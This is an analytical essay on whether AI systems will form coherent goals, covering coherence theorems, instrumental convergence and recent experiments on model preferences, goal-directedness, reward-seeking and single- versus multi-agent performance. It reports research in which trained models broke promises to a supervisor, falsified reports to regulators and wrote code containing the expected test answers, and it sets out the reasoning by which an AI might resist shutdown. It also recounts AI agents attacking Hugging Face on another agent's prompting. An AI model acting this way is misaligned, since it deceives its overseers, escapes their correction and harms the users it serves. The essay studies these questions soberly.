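An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it always ranks options in order of their expected utility under some utility function. The drug developer whose utilities are 100 for a full cure, 60 for a modest treatment and 0 for nothing is indifferent between a certain modest treatment and a 60% chance of a full cure with a 40% chance of nothing, since 0.6 × 100 = 60. These numbers describe the developer's preferences, and the developer doesn't have to calculate or store them.

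The theorem doesn't cover money pumps or intelligent machines, so theorists have to add three claims to reach a conclusion about AI: that capable systems won't let others exploit them, that only systems meeting all four conditions can avoid exploitation, and that a system with a utility function will steer the world towards the outcomes it favours. Critics have focused on the claims about exploitation and steering the world.

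### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches gets the maximum score at every step, and any other behaviour would score less. Even the coffee drinker's three payments maximise a function that favours exactly that series of swaps. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a more ordinary example. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started, with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

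The theorem therefore predicts little until someone specifies what the agent's utility depends on. If a trading program's utility depends only on its final bank balance, fraud does not in itself lower that utility. Another program's utility might count profit only if every trade was legal. Both programs can meet the four conditions, so consistency alone gives no reason to expect one that ignores the law.

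*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that when a utility function is a useful model of a system, the system's behaviour will usually look goal-directed. The twitching robot's utility function is useless for prediction because it merely lists the twitches, whereas assuming that a chess program is trying to win helps predict its moves in positions nobody has seen before. This is a sensible test for goals, but it doesn't show that every capable system would pass it.

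Grace replies that Shah showed only what is possible, whereas forecasters need to know what is likely. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for no more than the $5 membership offered. An outsider could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the assistant is really trying to find a good membership and save money, it has a reason to change how it weighs those two goals, and so do its developers. A rival assistant that didn't waste the dollar would also have an advantage.

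Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed, because a system that works against itself gets less done. A system that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, depending on the occasion, is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a preference for one particular sequence of trades. She accepts that nobody knows how strong this pressure toward consistency is. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, and a system without anything like preferences may have nothing to correct. Her argument gives good reason to expect that systems with goals will come to pursue them more efficiently, but much less reason to expect that systems without goals will acquire them.

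### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that only utility maximisers can avoid exploitation. He mainly disputes completeness, the assumption that an agent who prefers neither of two options must be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because it would have to give the egg and the album equal scores, and the egg plus a dollar would then score higher than the album.

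To build a money pump from a gap, let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B, then B for A−, and so lose a dollar, but its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A− to B. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

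He also checked the other results that AI researchers had cited as coherence theorems. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can be guaranteed to lose money, but they place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Gustafsson's book, which came out a few months before Thornley's post, contains the most developed reply. Gustafsson argues that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. Once A has gone, the fact that the agent could have kept it is a sunk cost, so it has no reason to refuse A−. On this principle, Gustafsson can make a cautious agent pay. The agent holds the egg, and accepting any offer ends the series:

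1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Either swap the egg for the album and pay $1, or keep the egg for nothing.

At the fourth offer the agent could choose either option, so at the third it takes the album to avoid the risk of paying for it later. At the second offer it could either pay $2 or wait for the album, so at the first it pays $1 to avoid the risk of paying $2, although it could have kept the egg for free.

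Thornley's rule also protects an agent from this series of offers. An agent that had refused to pay $1 would never agree to pay $2, so it could safely decline the first offer. The disagreement is about whether an agent's past choices should affect what it does now. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, but a forecaster needs to know what developers will build. A program can easily keep a list of the offers it has declined and consult it before each choice. Even if philosophers wouldn't call that program fully rational, it wouldn't lose money this way. The threat of exploitation is therefore weak evidence that capable systems will have complete preferences.

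In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it respects the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. That would undermine an assumption in Thornley's proof, and Thornley's agents would have to give up either this attractive principle or some of their protection.

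Completeness could also come from how developers train AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually collect human judgments by making people pick one of two answers, with no option to call them incomparable. If developers use these judgments to train a program that gives every answer a single score, any two answers can be compared by their scores. In that case, completeness results from how developers collect data, which they could change. A model that learns from those scores might still have incomplete preferences, just as people do after filling in a form that makes them choose.

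### Why most goals make power useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with a goal for the future would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists five that Bostrom identified: survival, keeping one's current goals, greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources. For example, a system whose goal is for its shop to make money can't run the shop if someone switches the system off. The shop is less likely to make money if someone gives the system a different goal, and the system can usually do more with a larger budget.

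The argument doesn't require a survival instinct. The system makes an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits:

resist being switched off if (P(success if on) − P(success if off)) × U(success) > cost of resisting

Suppose the shop has a 90% chance of success if the system stays on and 30% if it doesn't, and success is worth 100 to the system. Staying on then adds 60 in expected value. The system would resist being turned off if the effort and the risk of punishment reduced that value by 10, but not if they reduced it by 70. It would also have no reason to resist if its goal concerned only work it had already finished, or if it valued obeying its owner more than saving the shop. To make this comparison, the system needs what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which a chess program lacks.

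Goals without limits make the argument much stronger. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an agent whose only aim is to calculate the digits of pi. Because there is always another digit, it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove any threat to its work. An agent that wanted only the first million digits would have far less reason to do so, since an ordinary laptop could calculate them in seconds. Supporters of the thesis can reply that an agent maximising its chance of being right could always check its answer once more, but the benefit of each extra check shrinks very quickly. If each check catches 99% of the remaining errors, three checks leave at most a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, and even a slight preference for saving effort would then be enough to make the agent stop.

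Several theorists have tried to prove by counting options that power-seeking is typical. In a simple example, being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on keeps nine others open. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, nine agents in ten will want to stay on. But developers don't pick goals at random, and the result depends on counting shutdown as a single outcome. The world could go on in many different ways after a system is switched off, and the system might care which of them happens.

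The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined agents with random desires and found that they would be biased towards certain choices but not guaranteed to make them. According to *The Veto Variable*, Gallow found no such bias towards self-preservation and concluded that we shouldn't assume an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival.

Other recent work also supports a limited version of the thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in it but doubts that it can predict much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For instance, a large laboratory and a large television audience are useful for different goals. Tarsney considers the thesis more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence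 and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that fears of AI disempowering humanity require a strong version of the thesis, since an agent can find money useful without having good reason to take control from everyone else. Thorstad also argues that neither the leading informal defence nor the power-seeking theorems establish this strong version.

### Selection for tasks and for survival

Drexler argues that unbounded goals come from design choices, not from capability itself. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he supports this view by contrasting AI development with evolution. Animals evolved self-preservation before much intelligence, because only those that survived long enough to reproduce left descendants. AI models have no such history, since developers select them for performing tasks. In Drexler's view, a model can reason very well about self-preservation, or pursue a goal when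 the context calls for it, without being organised around either.

Bounded tasks can reverse the usual incentives to acquire resources and resist interference. A system that must finish a task on time and within budget does better by using fewer resources. If a project's plan includes dates for revising it, people who change the plan help the system do its job.

A long task can make survival useful even if nobody rewards it directly, which is the weak point in this argument. If a training task takes 1,000 steps, and each step has a 0.1% chance of an interruption that leaves the system with no reward, the system will finish about 37% of the time. A habit that reduces the risk to 0.01% per step would raise that to about 90%. Reinforcement learning would greatly strengthen that habit, whether it was saving backups or evading the person trying to stop the system.

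Developers can partly control this by leaving avoidable interruptions out of training, or by giving full reward to a system that stops when asked. Even without these measures, the habit might end with the task, like the persistence of the model trained to run a shop for a year. But as tasks grow longer and more varied, developers will find it harder to specify every obstacle that a system should leave alone.

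Selection also continues after training. If agents trade with their own budgets, the ones that waste money will run out and leave the market. Grace thinks this competition probably favours systems that value the resources they need to survive. In Drexler's flood project, by contrast, the city pays for each service and can replace it, so a service lasts by being useful to the city. How much AI systems resemble evolved creatures may therefore depend partly on whether people let them own things.

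AI systems can pursue harmful goals without a survival drive, as an attack in July 2026 showed. Hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) reports that they adopted this goal from another AI agent and that no human had supplied it. This fits Drexler's view that context activates goals in a model. It also raises a concern about his proposal for many bounded services, because one system's message was enough to give many others a harmful task.

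### What the theory predicts about real systems

The theory most reliably predicts only that a system with existing preferences should become more consistent where its inconsistencies cause losses for someone who can correct them. For example, a purchasing agent that companies use every day should become hard to exploit over prices, but its views on art could remain inconsistent because nobody loses money when they conflict.

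Even in purchasing, perfect consistency may not be worth the computation it requires, which the theorems do not account for. Checking every pair among 1,000 options takes 499,500 comparisons, not counting lotteries over those options, so a system with limited computing power might sensibly tolerate small inconsistencies.

The pressure for consistency can apply to a whole company as well as to each agent in it, so it doesn't determine how many systems there will be. In Grace's example, an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball while their AI buys one for $15. Each may be perfectly consistent, but together they could have done better. To become consistent, the company could put one agent in charge or give a thousand separate services the same price list.

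The theorems also don't determine what a system's preferences will be about, or how far into the future they will extend. A translation service could have coherent preferences about translations and none about anything else, while a unified agent could have coherent preferences about the next thousand years. To predict which of these a given training method will produce, researchers would need a theory that connects training to goals. Levine invites mathematicians to start by defining "goal" and "belief" precisely enough for researchers to measure both in an AI system, or establish that it has neither. Some researchers have begun testing language models' choices for completeness and transitivity, as in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

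## Experiments on whether today's models have coherent goals

Tests of completeness and transitivity show whether a model's choices are consistent, but a model with consistent choices may still have no goal of its own. The consistency may come from a lasting goal acquired in training, which would push the model's choices in the same direction across unrelated tasks, whatever the user wanted. Or it may come from a goal in the user's prompt, which the model drops when the task ends. A unified agent needs lasting goals, whereas Drexler's services can work with goals set by the prompt.

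### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

For *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

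There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 events, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close. They then gave each event *x* an average utility μ<sub>*x*</sub> and a variance σ<sub>*x*</sub>², which allows for answers that vary from one attempt to the next. The predicted chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

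Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any difference into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 1 and ten dollars has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives an 84% probability that the model will choose the kayak.

The researchers scored the fit by using the utilities to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. A prediction counts as correct if the model picked the favoured event more often than the other. Guessing at random would score about 50%. This test avoids the problem of the twitching robot, because each event gets a single average utility, which has to predict comparisons the researchers didn't use to fit it.

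The fit improved steadily as models got larger. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, also became less common. Random answers about three events would be circular a quarter of the time, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

Two further tests come closer to measuring goals. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which one situation makes a later outcome more likely, as working hard makes a promotion more likely. Larger models tended to value the earlier situation according to how much they valued the later outcome. The pattern disappeared when the researchers reversed the odds so that hard work made promotion less likely. In the second, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would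 save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

The study also bears on Bostrom's claim that agents will try to keep their current goals. Larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had flipped, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes. Larger models were also more averse to gaining power by coercion, but models' moderate liking for other kinds of power did not change with size.

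These preferences came from training rather than the user's instructions, so they offer some support for lasting goals. But the models only ranked sentences, and even stable rankings don't show that a model plans to bring about what it prefers. The rankings were also easy to change. The researchers retrained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%.

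### How much the wording matters

Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can be sensitive to trivial features of a prompt, such as its formatting. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B". They also placed the questions after long passages of software code. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

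The high correlation is reassuring about the overall ranking, but less so about any single choice. Rewording is unlikely to reverse a preference between outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and a gift of half a million dollars, and pairs like that keep the correlation high even if many closer choices flip.

Changing the order of the options made a clearer difference. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever event came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging the results from the two orders turned "always A" into a 50–50 split and made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

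Their interpretation is plausible, but a 50–50 split could also be one of Thornley's preferential gaps. Researchers could test this by adding a dollar to one option and checking whether the model still splits its answers evenly. *Utility Engineering* measures completeness mainly by how confidently models choose, which doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The form of the question can matter even more than its wording. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did this by fitting a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives in each country and comparing the curves. But if someone asks GPT-4o outright, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's. Its training may have taught it to hide a real preference, or it may just have learned to answer the two kinds of question differently.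 Neither kind of question tests what it would do if it controlled a hospital's budget.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

In principle, a model could rank outcomes consistently and still behave erratically when it tries to bring one about, since picking "A" or "B" takes one step and running a company takes many thousands. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking whether models that fail at a task fail in the same way each time.

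They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a shop needs to order 10 boxes of stock, and a researcher runs three AI systems on the task four times each.

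| System | Boxes ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Smaller model | 12, 12, 16, 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Larger model | 9, 9, 13, 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The system that always orders 14 might be pursuing the wrong goal, such as filling the warehouse. The larger model has much less error than the smaller one but higher error-incoherence, because its bias is lower and its variance is the same.

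Hägele and colleagues adapted this split to each kind of task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on repairs to real software, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For software repairs, they recorded which automated checks each attempt passed and compared that record with one in which every check passed.

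Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average but noticeably more incoherent. In one case, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time they asked it about being disconnected, although a settled wish to keep running should have shown up in its answers.

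Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to copy a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

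The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes further than their results support. Error-incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable in every respect, as it would in the table if the larger model's variance fell from 4 to 3. Bias also needn't come from a goal, since a model that has learned a false chemistry fact will give the same wrong answer every time.

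Variance can also be reduced. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. Averaging four runs of the larger model in the table would cut its variance from 4 to 1 and its error from 5 to 2. Averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email, but the agent can check its plans before it acts. Allowing more reasoning also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

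The tasks all had known right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right things for them. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. The findings therefore support neither the view that models have lasting goals nor the view that the prompt sets their goals, but they do count against the idea that a more capable model automatically becomes steadier over a long task.

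### How fully models pursue a goal they are given

Failing at a task might mean that a model can't do it, or that it didn't fully try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring the model's abilities on small pieces of the task. They then work out how well it would do if it used those abilities fully, and compare that with what it achieves:

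goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used all of its ability, even if it did the task badly, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model's measuring skill would let it average 17 centimetres, but it averages only 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

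Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. In tasks that involved building with blocks, models often measured each block fewer times than they did when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building anyway. Its readings for two of the blocks differed by 0.12 centimetres, but the typical error on blocks of that height is about one centimetre. Averaging 25 readings would have reduced the error to about 0.2 centimetres.

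The models' order on the scale stayed roughly the same across four tasks, and mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower after it fell. This suggests that persistence is partly a general trait. It is also distinct from skill. GPT-4o followed instructions to build a tower almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below its abilities.

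These results all concern goals set by the prompt. Models pursue such goals largely but not completely, and pursuing them is what a service needs to do. The shortfall might come from other objectives learned in training, such as keeping answers short, but Everitt and colleagues did not measure those. They tested models in only one simple world of blocks and had to leave out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their actions. Today's agents developed from those reasoning models, so the scores are a poor guide to how persistent current systems are.

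*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a similar question and also examined an agent's internal activity. The agent coped well when its surroundings changed but the task stayed equally hard, and when the task required intermediate goals. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals could sway it. An agent with a firm goal of its own should ignore such cues, so this result fits better with a model that takes its goals from its immediate context. The agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise took their goal from another agent's message.

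### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

Drexler warned against assuming that a system trained with rewards has reward as its goal, and researchers can now test whether it does. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work. The model might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what users want.

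Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote thousands of fake documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards code with double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other set reverses the two preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The measure is the difference between the copies:

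grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference. The two preferences have to conflict because, when the researchers taught a model only one, it often inferred that everyone else shared it, so they couldn't tell whose preference it was following. They taught the preferences through training rather than stating them in a prompt because models can recognise such a prompt as a test.

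The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks and three matters of coding style, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

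Style matters little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Training stage | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

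The late model had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it more dishonest. But it almost stopped lying when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second experiment, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

The researchers checked their method on models whose motives they knew. They trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified each model's motive, although it had trouble with the one trained to please users. They also tested two models that the AI safety group Redwood Research had allowed to learn to cheat on programming tests. Learning to cheat raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

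Some models show the same tendency without any false documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a late-stage model that was supposed to give a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This is the best evidence among these experiments that training can give a model an aim its users didn't ask for, and that the aim can carry over from one task to another. It doesn't show that the model has the kind of lasting goal a unified agent would need. A model whose only goal is a high score on the current task has nothing left to pursue when the task ends, and the tasks here were mostly short. A model might also seek approval to protect a longer-term goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. The test can't distinguish these motives.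 That would require a task in which pleasing the grader now would set back a longer-term goal.

Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, and the models they tested had not gone through the safety training that OpenAI gives a model before release. They also revised the documents many times before their method worked reliably, and they warn that if it finds nothing in a new model, the problem may be in the documents.

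That warning matters for the first outside attempt to repeat the work, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026). vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have taught it to please graders, or this version of the test may have missed that tendency. Either way, one training run at OpenAI is weak evidence of how other companies' models will turn out.

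### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A theory of which traits training strengthens could help explain why the two models differed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. These measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the argument that more varied training makes models more likely to seek reward.

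Training on a wider variety of tasks could favour general habits over separate routines for each kind of task. As a simplified example, suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 rounds, split evenly among its tasks. With ten kinds of task, the model practises each 1,000 times, which is plenty to learn a separate routine for each. With 1,000 kinds, it practises each only ten times, so a routine that suits one kind gets very little reinforcement, while a general habit such as working out what the grader will score highly could earn reward in all 10,000 rounds.

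*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. Even if a model rarely thinks about reward at the start of training, enough variety can make such thinking dominant by the end. The relationship between the starting probability and the variety required is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor. A toy model can show that this mechanism is possible, but only experiments can establish the size of the factor in real training.

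Sincerely trying to do what the user wants is also a general habit, and with good graders it too would earn reward in nearly every round. Varied tasks alone therefore don't determine whether a model learns this habit or learns to study the grader. The two habits earn different rewards when the grader makes a mistake, such as accepting code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If that happened in 200 of the 10,000 rounds, those 200 would favour the model that studies the grader. Developers can weaken this pressure by fixing the graders. They can also tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable in that setting, so that it no longer goes against its instructions by doing so.

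That second technique, called inoculation prompting, is one reason Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers it far from certain that models will come to care mainly about doing well in training. But Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that current models' misbehaviour, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers, increasingly resembles an attempt to score well, even if it is still "somewhat incoherent". Such models can be hard to trust even with a limited task, because customers want the work done properly and can't always check it.

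## Performance and cost of one general system against many specialised ones

Customers can compare systems by results and price even when they can't check every detail of the work. Companies have a reason to buy specialised services if these do better work for the same money, but Drexler's picture loses much of its commercial appeal if one general model does better. Ngo expected that dividing intellectual work would make it worse, and researchers have since run enough controlled comparisons to say when it does.

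A comparison between one system and many is fair only if both have the same budget. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six parts of a budget: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Five agents that confer for three rounds make about fifteen calls to a model. If they beat one agent that makes a single call, the cause could be their teamwork or the fourteen extra calls.

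### What integration and division each save

A general model can apply what it learns in one field to another. If it has learned algebra from physics problems, it doesn't have to learn it again for accounting, whereas specialised models might each have to learn it separately.

A single system also loses nothing at handovers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M a message written from C:

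information about Y in M ≤ information about Y in C

An agent that makes perfect use of C can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M.

The history of AI offers another argument for integration. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods exploiting growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems that relied on researchers' knowledge of a field. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, built-in knowledge helped at first and then held progress back. A team of agents with roles chosen by a person is also hand-built, so by Sutton's reasoning larger models should eventually do without it. But a useful division of labour could also emerge from training, which would fit his argument equally well.

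Dividing work among several agents can also save money and time, because a small model can handle easy requests cheaply and the agents can work at the same time. Each agent can also start with a short context, meaning the text it has to take into account. This helps because real models use long contexts imperfectly, whereas Tran and Kiela's proof assumes perfect use.

Transfer between skills may also be weaker than it seems, at least in people. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants read about a general who splits his army to attack a fortress from several directions, then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. Only three of the 15 thought of using weak rays from several directions. Similarly, neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients. Kilov concludes that an "archipelago of experts",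 made of millions of specialised modules, could count as general intelligence. Such a system might not be cheaper to build, though. People specialise partly because they have limited time to practise, but a model can train on neurology and cardiology together.

### Which tasks gain from several agents

The broadest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents under an orchestrator, agents debating as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps.

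| Task | Single agent's score | Change with several agents, relative to that score |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% working separately, −19% under an orchestrator |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was almost zero, at −0.3%, so the choice of task mattered far more than the number of agents.

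The agents' logs help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft took a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, move the blocks and craft. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and an inventory check to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

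Teams were also less efficient, with single agents achieving about three times as many successes per token as teams under an orchestrator. Adding more agents to a team brings diminishing returns. Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams developed applications, tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents, while total use kept rising.

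Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The statistical support for this threshold weakened when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks, so they describe it as a tendency. Teams also didn't always help much where single agents did badly. Single agents did about as badly at web research and command-line tasks as at financial analysis, but teams helped much less with the first two.

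### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, used the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash to run multi-agent systems whose designers had reported large gains with ChatGPT. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores.

| Test | ChatGPT, alone and in a team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone and in a team | Share of errors the team removed, older and newer model |
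|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 67.0%, 87.7% | 90.2%, 93.2% | 63%, 31% |
| MBPP (coding) | 52.2%, 68.2% | 79.6%, 80.8% | 33%, 6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77%, 85% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 35%, 13% |

Part of the decline was unavoidable, because a model that scores 94% alone can gain at most six points. But teams also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors. They were also expensive, reading between 4 and 220 times as many tokens as a single model on most of the tests. The main exception to the decline was AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the team still did consistently better. As models improve, teams may therefore keep their advantage mainly on harder problems.

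*PACE* includes a simple model of how discussion can start to do harm. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, *r* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and *w* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *w*

Suppose *r* is 30% and *w* is 10%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy gain six points, but agents that start at 90% lose six. The break-even point is *r*/(*r* + *w*), or 75%. Both *r* and *w* would change as models improved, so this calculation only illustrates the mechanism. Gao and colleagues describe a mathematics team in which one agent found the correct answer, 55. A summary did not convey the solution, and in the next round that agent settled on 28.

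### Comparisons with equal budgets

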